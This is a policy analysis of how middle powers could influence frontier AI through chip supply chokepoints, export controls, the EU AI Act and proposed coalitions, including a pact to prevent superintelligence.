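*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains what governments can do with this kind of concentration. Companies looking for efficiency tend to build networks in which most business passes through a few hubs. A government that controls a hub can cut adversaries off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

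To do this, a government needs physical or legal control over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman's two cases show why both matter. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages among some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and the EU could demand its data and shut banks out of it if they agreed to do so. American agencies could collect information from the internet without any ally's consent, because so much traffic passed through the United States and so many of the big internet companies were based there. But the agencies had no legal means to make those companies cut off other countries.

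Farrell and Newman expected few governments to benefit from controlling the hubs of a network, naming the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China. They thought others might at most play a disruptive role. They also expected that states sharing control of the hubs would have to coordinate. This applies to AI chips, whose hubs are in at least five jurisdictions besides the United States.

A bank cut off from SWIFT loses access the same day, whereas a chipmaker that can no longer buy lithography machines keeps the ones it has. But a government may not need to cut off supply. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in the network brings. A credible threat can bring that advantage without cutting off supply.

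### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, even if the goods contain no American parts. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American etching, deposition or inspection machines, so the rule can cover almost every advanced chip.

Huawei was the first big target of US controls on foreign-made chips. In 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. TSMC, in Taiwan, stopped taking Huawei's orders that May, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. The US extended the rule to advanced AI chips for any buyer in China in October 2022, and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. SK Hynix therefore needs American permission to sell HBM made in South Korea to buyers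 in China.

A related rule covers foreign goods that do contain American parts. It usually applies only if those parts make up more than a set share of the goods' value, often 25 per cent, but in 2023 the Commerce Department lowered the threshold to zero for some lithography machines.

A foreign company that defied these rules would risk losing the American machines, software and customers it needs to stay in business. That risk weakens the position of any middle power that seems to meet Farrell and Newman's conditions. The Netherlands, for example, has legal control over ASML, but the United States has partial legal control over it too.

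### Which countries have both a chokepoint and the law

EU law lets member states add their own export controls for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government used that power in 2023.

Germany would find it hard to use its chokepoint. Zeiss sells its mirrors to ASML within the EU's single market, where most goods need no export licence. To stop these sales, the German government would have to disrupt the single market and start a dispute with the Dutch government. It has more influence by backing or resisting Dutch decisions.

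Japan also has both, and has used them against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers' factories never stopped. The South Korean government subsidised local suppliers, and companies found other sources. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, having gained little from them.

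Taiwan has the largest chokepoint in the chip supply chain after the Netherlands, and it has a working export licensing system. It put Huawei and SMIC on its export control list in June 2025. That September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended the limits within days. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and probably for its survival, so it is hard to imagine Taiwan threatening to withhold chips from American companies.

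South Korea's position in memory chips is almost as strong as Taiwan's in processors, and it has the legal power to restrict exports. But China could punish Samsung and SK Hynix through their factories there. Those factories also depend on permission from the United States, which replaced their waivers with yearly approvals at the end of 2025.

All of these governments except Germany could lawfully order a cut at short notice, but they mostly lack the freedom to do so against US wishes.

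### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict exports

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against it for months, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had just expired, and the Dutch government did not renew it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

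Washington went much further in October 2022, when it restricted sales of American chip-making tools to China. American toolmakers complained that foreign competitors would simply take their business. The Biden administration needed both the Netherlands and Japan, because Nikon sells an alternative to ASML's better DUV machines. Officials from the three governments reached an agreement in Washington in January 2023 but never published it, so its content shows only in the rules that followed:

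- Japan has required licences since 23 July 2023 for 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for cleaning, etching and inspecting wafers.
- The Netherlands has required licences since 1 September 2023 for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, from a model known as the NXT:2000i upwards.

Neither government named China in its rules. The six months or more between agreement and enforcement gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up, and in early 2024 China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales.

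In October 2023 the United States went further and claimed authority over sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories, because the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought the same two models under its own licensing. ASML could now apply in The Hague instead of Washington, but it faced essentially the same restriction. That December the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign chip-making tools and exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had comparable controls. In effect, the United States let allies keep control of their own licensing if they used it roughly as Washington wished.

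This record is better evidence of American leverage than of the Dutch and Japanese leverage it is often taken to prove. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government started the policy or decided its purpose, though each had some room to bargain. The Dutch protected ASML's sales of older machines for several years, and Japan avoided singling out China.

### The MATCH Act and Pax Silica

The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would add a deadline to this informal pressure. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they did not, Stanciuc explains, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already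 own, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

The Dutch have resisted openly. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members of parliament warned Congress that it risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect. Prime minister Rob Jetten sought French support and announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Supporters of the MATCH Act had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill in December, but it may slip to next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

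The same governments are cooperating with Washington elsewhere. Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank, lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25.

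The Netherlands took part in the launch but did not sign until June 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) presents membership as strengthening the country's economic security and its leading role in chips. Sjoerdsma also lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same trip to Washington. Taiwan, which makes the chips that the group most wants to protect, has only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips attributes this to China's claim to the island.

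Joining Pax Silica commits a country to little, since the founding declaration is not binding (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*). Ten of the group's members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Combs does not list the Netherlands among the signatories.

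Pax Silica includes most of the countries whose help a cap on chips would need. But one of its purposes is to reduce dependence on China, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept it as an impartial enforcer of an agreement that also bound the United States.

### How fast a supply cut would bite

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose yearly sales had always grown at that rate, and call last year's sales 1. Sales the year before were 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the year before that 0.16. The total ever sold is then

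1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67.

Last year's chips make up 1/1.67, or 60 per cent, of that total. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, but using that year's actual rate raises the share only to about 61 per cent.

If every supplier stopped selling AI chips tomorrow, the chips already sold would keep running, and buyers would lose only the growth they had expected. Without a halt, total capacity would be 2.5 times as large after one year and 6.25 times as large after two. A halt would therefore leave the world with 40 per cent of the capacity it would otherwise have had after one year, and 16 per cent after two.

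Stopping the sale of lithography machines would take effect more slowly, because existing factories could still make chips. The last column below assumes these factories keep producing at last year's rate but cannot increase it.

| Time after the cut | Capacity if chip sales stop | Capacity if chip sales stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 82% |
| 1 year | 40% | 64% |
| 2 years | 16% | 35% |
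| 3 years | 6% | 18% |

*Percentages of the capacity that would have existed without a cut. Chips that fail or retire are left out.*

Even the last column probably overstates the effect of a Dutch embargo. TSMC could move production lines from phone chips to AI chips, and Nvidia could get more computing out of each wafer with a better design. Machines ASML had already delivered would also still be coming into use. A ban on servicing would take effect faster, since lithography machines need regular spare parts and visits from engineers.

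The absolute amount of computing power matters more for AI safety than the shortfall. Epoch AI rates one American data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips. The site would reach California's threshold in about four days at the training speed assumed earlier for hidden data centres. A complete halt in chip sales would not delay that run. Software improvements also allow a fixed stock of chips to do more each year. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

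A general halt to chip sales would also preserve the American lead in AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Chinese officials would see a halt as a way of making that lead permanent, whatever the suppliers intended.

### What a cut costs the supplier

Quell reports that ASML expects China to provide around 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third the year before. Total sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, and at that pace a fifth of a year's sales would be a little over €9 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the American bill at up to $9 billion. Losing those sales would hurt ASML, but it could bear the loss because it made a net profit of €5 billion in one quarter.

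A supply cut aimed at the United States would be far more expensive. ASML sells its machines to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron, and cannot choose which of the resulting chips go to American AI developers. To slow those developers, the Dutch government would have to stop deliveries to factories that make chips for everyone, which would eliminate most of ASML's revenue and raise the price of phones and cars worldwide. TSMC knows whose chips it is making and could refuse particular customers, but it is under the authority of Taiwan's government, which can't risk a break with Washington.

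Middle powers that restrict chip technology also risk retaliation. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their export rules, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use and that come largely from China. China targeted the Netherlands more directly in 2025, after the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple car chips costing a few cents each. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finishes most of the chips, and carmakers on several continents warned of shortages. Although the Netherlands makes the industry's most advanced machine, it gave way in November and suspended its order seven weeks after issuing it.

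The United States could also retaliate, and more effectively, by withholding the light source made in San Diego that ASML needs to build EUV machines.

Restricting sales also teaches customers, over time, to do without the supplier. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some evidence supports it. SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for Huawei by 2023 with DUV machines alone, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) found it closing in on Samsung in contract manufacturing. In ordinary memory, China's CXMT raised its market share from 4 to 10 per cent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese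 team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

China was spending heavily on its own chip industry before the Dutch restricted exports, so the controls cannot explain all of that spending. They probably removed any remaining doubt in Beijing about whether to rely on foreign tools. A threat to cut supplies therefore becomes less effective each time a government carries it out, and a middle power with one irreplaceable company has more to lose from this than the United States.

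### Enforcing an agreement or forcing one

Controlling chip supply is a much better way to enforce an agreement that the United States and China have already accepted than to push either country into accepting one. A supplier that cut off chips to the United States would see the effects come too slowly and fall on the wrong customers, and it would invite retaliation it could not withstand. Several suppliers acting together would be harder to punish, but their cut would be just as slow to take effect.

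Suppliers have little left to threaten China with, because it has never been able to buy an EUV machine and won't sign a treaty for fear of losing access to one. They could instead offer to relax controls, for example by licensing sales of better DUV machines in return for inspections. Washington has made similar trades. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. But the Dutch could not make Beijing such an offer alone, because the US foreign direct product rule would let Washington cancel it.

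If both powers had accepted a limit, American law would reinforce the suppliers' controls instead of overriding them. The panopticon effect would also become useful, because ASML knows where its machines are and memory makers know how many stacks of HBM they have shipped. An H100 uses five stacks, so sales of five million stacks could not have produced more than a million H100s. Inspectors could compare such totals with the chips that each government declared, and a large gap would point to smuggling or hidden data centres. Suppliers could provide these figures without cutting anyone off, so customers would have no new reason to replace them.

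A supply cut would still be a weak punishment for breaking the agreement, and it would become weaker as the agreement slowed the growth of computing capacity. At today's growth rate, a country that lost its supply for a year would have 40 per cent of the capacity it expected. If the agreement limited growth to 20 per cent a year, the country would have 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of what it expected. It could also use the chips it already had for forbidden training during the cut. The penalty would deter a government that wanted to keep expanding for many years, but not one that thought a single training run would settle the competition.

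## Regulating frontier developers through market access

A country with no irreplaceable machine to withhold can still require foreign AI companies to follow certain rules if they want to sell to its people. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its headquarters. OpenAI, for example, has to follow European rules to sell in Paris.

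### Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect

Companies that change a product to satisfy European law often sell the changed product everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect, which she defines as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets" (quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*). The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Many multinationals found it easier to follow GDPR-style rules everywhere than to manage different privacy rules in different countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* This is called the de facto effect, to distinguish it from the de jure effect, in which other governments copy the European law.

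EU policymakers wanted the AI Act to spread in the same way, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* notes. Forecasts differed on whether it would. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both effects for parts of the draft law. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted influence abroad but only a limited Brussels effect.

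Bradford's theory sets five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The people or things it regulates must not be able to move out of its reach easily, and it must be hard to make one version of the product for that market and another for everyone else.

The EU's market of about 450 million consumers gives it leverage over frontier developers, but it also depends on them, since no European company offers a frontier model. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026) puts the three big American cloud companies' share of the European market at roughly 70 per cent and argues that fines and audits are weak tools against companies that Europe relies on so heavily. If the EU banned a leading model, it would hurt its own businesses as well as the developer.

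Capacity is a bigger weakness. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reports that the EU's new enforcement team started work with 38 staff. The team sent its first questions to more than 30 companies, so it had little more than one official for each. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU also buys in expertise, including from METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models and has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* predicts that Europe will rely mainly on American testing methods until it has more capacity.

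The EU's AI Act binds developers and carries large fines, but it does not say how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to withhold it.

Moving offices and data centres out of Europe would not free developers from the Act as long as they still had European customers. But a company that uses its best model only for its own research in California has no European sales of that model to lose.

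The last condition, that the product be hard to split, has caused the most argument. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes a compliance team that must choose between a set of documents made for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also accept. His wider argument, as Schwab and colleagues summarise it, is that once companies had rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, they had no reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes a separate version for each market too expensive.

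Each argument fits some duties better than others. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs the same whether the developer uses the results in one country or fifty. Protecting the model from theft also helps everyone, since a thief needs only one copy. But a developer can turn on a filter for dangerous questions in Germany and leave it off in Texas.

A delay before launch is the easiest requirement for a developer to follow in one market and not in others. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer expects a new model to earn €2 million a day in the EU and €10 million a day elsewhere, and that European testing rules delay the launch by 30 days. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost 30 × €12 million, or €360 million, while delaying it only in the EU would cost €60 million. The developer would probably run the tests once and use the results worldwide, but the rest of the world would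 get the model before the tests were finished.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk above the 10²⁵ operations of training compute mentioned earlier. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models have four main duties:

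1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU.
3. Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and attack.

The code of practice was published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a report on each model and a framework for managing severe risks, such as loss of control or help with making biological weapons. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

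Companies that refuse to sign the code must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in another way. Signing does not prove compliance. Only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and Schwab and colleagues found that none existed yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU.

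According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company solely for refusing a request for information.

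| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce them |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring (originally August 2026) |
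| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but left enforcement against frontier developers on schedule. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two lines of inquiry, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency.

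The Commission has also threatened much stronger measures. In September, when asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The summer's incidents showed how much the EU still relied on the companies for information. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that access had taken about three months. Such delays limit the value of a legal right to test models if customers are already using them.

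### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' study with economy-wide binding duties for developers. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Both laws use a compute threshold, but the Korean one covers far fewer models.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk, but the developer can argue otherwise | The strictest duties apply only if the model is also state of the art and could have a severe impact |
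| Catastrophic risks named | Yes, in detail in the code | None |
| Reporting of serious incidents | To the AI Office | No channel in the Act or its decree |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) as enacted |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's systemic-risk duties but not South Korea's strictest ones. South Korea's maximum fine is also too small to matter to a large developer, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines. South Korea's influence therefore depends on companies wanting good relations with its government. The government may soon close one gap, since a draft notice on the most powerful models was out for consultation in summer 2026.

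### Binding rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and territories and in the EU itself. They chose places from nine regional groups, partly based on which languages they could read. To check that the sample covered a wide range, they scored each place on six factors, including economic weight, computing resources and diplomacy. Scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France.

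Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills for four kinds of provision:

- duties to assess systemic risks
- ways to test models or check claims about them
- prohibitions, and monitoring to detect breaches
- duties to report serious incidents

They recorded who had to act, when, and the consequences of not acting. If a full search found nothing, they recorded that too. Anthropic's Claude models proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

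The search produced 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, of which 85, or 22 per cent, were binding. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. According to the study, ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, but it names only nine. The tenth is probably the United Arab Emirates, because its only binding text comes from a financial free zone in Dubai.

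Even the binding rules mostly concern people other than developers. Britain's binding rules are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Those in Brazil cover areas such as courts and election campaigns. Of 136 provisions on testing, six were binding, and two of those applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. According to the paper's abstract, only the EU has a binding duty of this kind, which suggests the Korean one is a borderline case.

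Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions had a binding rule in force requiring developers to report serious AI incidents. No prohibition specified a capability level at which it would take effect. Most governments have told someone to run tests but have not defined a passing result.

These results are poor evidence for a de jure Brussels effect. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted bills that would put binding duties on developers, but none had passed. An expert told the researchers that the Chilean government's text closely followed the EU Act. Universities, companies and civil society groups opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not pushed it forward.

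Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers can gain influence without waiting for a treaty. Governments could give their testing institutes the power to act on what they find, a power only the European AI Office has now. Several large economies could ask for the same evidence of safety when they buy AI systems. A country with little power over developers could pass its incident records to the AI Office, which can demand answers from a company or restrict its sales. Kenya could do this once it has built the reporting channel promised in its national strategy.

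The study covers what official texts require, which can differ from practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may have more influence than its lack of binding rules suggests. The categories came partly from the EU Act, which helps explain why the EU scored so well. The search ended three days before the AI Office could enforce anything, so the study cannot show whether enforcement works.

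### How developers have responded

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, offers the best evidence on whether companies withhold products. It examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies made 11 per cent of these releases later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and the equivalent figure for the UK was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, where it delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases.

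GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

Most of these delays did not keep Europeans from the best models. Users in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but European software developers could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay any public releases in either market. GovAI suggests that American national security restrictions may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

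It is harder to show that the Act has made developers safer worldwide. The large American developers now publish safety frameworks that cover their models wherever they sell them, which fits a de facto Brussels effect. But several had written frameworks before the Act applied, many promised them in Seoul in 2024, and California now requires them too. The EU did not start the practice, but it has probably made it harder for companies to abandon.

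In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators and legal permission for AI companies to coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this had become law in Europe a year earlier and that Amodei did not mention it. The overlap is partial, since the Act requires developers to test their models but does not require outside testing. Still, European officials can now ask companies to adopt in Europe the practices their own executives publicly recommend.

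### Early rules and American pressure

The Astralis Foundation credits the AI Act with the first binding rules aimed at frontier companies. Supporters of early regulation argue that details matter most while companies are still deciding how to work. If the rules are vague, each company invents its own procedures, which become expensive to change later. Christoph thinks the EU could influence the models themselves, not only their documentation, if it specifies early enough which risks developers must reduce. This argument favours precise rules on testing and security over general principles, because developers can most easily carry those duties over to other markets.

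The opposing argument is that Washington can deter enforcement by threatening trade retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a count of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. But the largest share concerned restrictions on moving data across borders, followed by digital services taxes and cloud regulation, so the count is weak evidence of opposition to frontier safety rules in particular.

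The Centre also presents the Digital Omnibus as a case of governments weakening rules under pressure from business. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies wanted delays too. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The EU then postponed the rules that affected European companies most and kept those for frontier developers, which suggests that American pressure was not decisive.

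A serious test would be an order that cost an American developer a lot of money. A company with €40 billion in yearly turnover, 15 per cent of it from the EU, could be fined up to €1.2 billion, while losing the European market would cost it €6 billion in sales every year. It would therefore have good reason to pay for tests, reports and better security, but much less reason to accept a long halt to development, because it could lose its position in every other market. It could leave Europe instead, and European businesses would lose the model while its development continued elsewhere.

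## Acting as a coalition without the United States and China

A developer that could do without its European customers might not be able to do without those in Japan, Canada, Brazil and India as well. Several proposals would therefore have middle powers act together, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. They differ on whether the coalition should try to stop the most dangerous research, bargain for access to American models, or build alternatives to them. Some analysts think it should not try to stop the research and should prepare for the effects of AI instead.

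### Dependence on American and Chinese models

The best American models run on servers their developers control, so a developer can cut off foreign customers within hours if its government orders it to. By contrast, anyone can download many of the best Chinese models, and a downloaded copy keeps working whatever Beijing decides, though it falls behind if no new release follows. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that these models cost very little to obtain, which makes it hard for other countries to justify paying for a rival model.

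How much a cut-off would hurt depends on the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, a country that loses access to American models can switch to Chinese ones and fall a few months behind. If the gap is large and progress is fast, the United States has both the means and the motive to keep its best systems at home. The paper calls this scenario "Chokepoint World" and argues that a strong position in the supply chain would be worth most there, because a country could trade it for access.

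Many governments are trying not to choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan, which helped launch the Call for Control, benefits from both American and Chinese investment, but Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes its position as a "very precarious spot". Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the great powers and that AI will make this worse.

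### A pact to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to sign a binding pact to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, rejects the plan but calls it an "admirably honest" account of what changing frontier development from outside would take. Neither great power would have to consent at the start. The case for the pact has six premises:

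1. Superintelligence would be a disaster for middle powers whoever built it. It might escape human control, and if it didn't, it could let one country dominate the others permanently.
2. Middle powers cannot win a race to build it. If they side with the likely winner, they have to trust that country to respect their sovereignty once it no longer needs them.
3. Together, they control enough trade and technology to change what Washington and Beijing do.
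4. They would agree in advance on penalties for particular kinds of research and impose them in unison, so that retaliation fell on all of them.
5. Each new member would raise the cost of staying out, until one of the great powers preferred joining to racing.
6. All this would happen before either great power thought it was close to winning.

The coalition would mainly use trade restrictions, controlling exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limiting imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Penalties would grow as a non-member's research became more dangerous, up to full economic isolation and, in extreme cases, non-economic measures.

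An outsider could avoid the penalties by accepting verification of the kind described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That draft treaty would start with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council. The pact is a plan for getting the two countries to join such a treaty.

The pact would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. A government that signed early would therefore have no obligations until enough others had signed. The population requirement is much harder to meet. The EU, the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30 per cent of world GDP but have only about 9 per cent of its people. Adding India, which has almost 18 per cent, would bring them above the threshold. Without India, they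 would need other countries with about as many people as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil combined. The 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, which requires far less of them, have roughly 15 per cent of world GDP and 6 per cent of its people.

The fifth premise is that if the coalition became large while the United States and China were still racing, each would have a reason to join before the other. If China joined first, it would regain the coalition's trade and leave the United States to face everyone else alone. The United States could do the same to China. But this works only if each prefers a world without superintelligence to a chance of building it alone under sanctions.

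That preference depends on timing, which is where the plan is most likely to fail. Its supporters accept that a government expecting victory within a few years might endure enormous losses, so even economic isolation might be too weak. The AI Security Institute's November warning to Burnham suggests there may not be much time. A treaty that needs India's signature, or those of four other very large countries, could easily take too long.

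The fourth premise is also doubtful. Members that act together share responsibility for imposing a penalty but not necessarily the damage from retaliation, because the United States could put tariffs on one member and offer another an exemption. Leicht sees "great rewards for defection" in a group with such varied politics. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for members who leave, which might hold the coalition together but would also make governments slower to join.

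Every member would lose some access to American AI services, and the most dependent economies would suffer most. Countries that make chips or chip-making equipment would also lose their best customers.

### Backing the United States in return for guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the same fear of being at the mercy of whoever builds superintelligence, but proposes that middle powers help the United States and make sure it pays them. Its argument can be set out as follows:

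1. American companies will probably build superintelligence, and without a plan other countries will lose almost all their economic and military weight.
2. The United States is not certain to beat China, so it needs its allies' chips, data-centre sites and diplomatic and military support.
3. In return, middle powers can demand frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.
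4. If the United States refuses, they can credibly threaten to turn to China.
5. Access would keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.
6. The guarantee would still hold once the United States no longer needed help.

The fifth premise is more plausible than it may sound. Producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the wealth their inventions created. Competition between AI companies selling similar products could also lower prices, leaving more of the gains with their customers.

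The threat to turn to China is much less convincing. It would ultimately mean selling chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, which Forethought admits is far outside what governments now consider. Japan and South Korea would in effect be arming a neighbour that American forces help protect them from. American export law could also block many of the sales.

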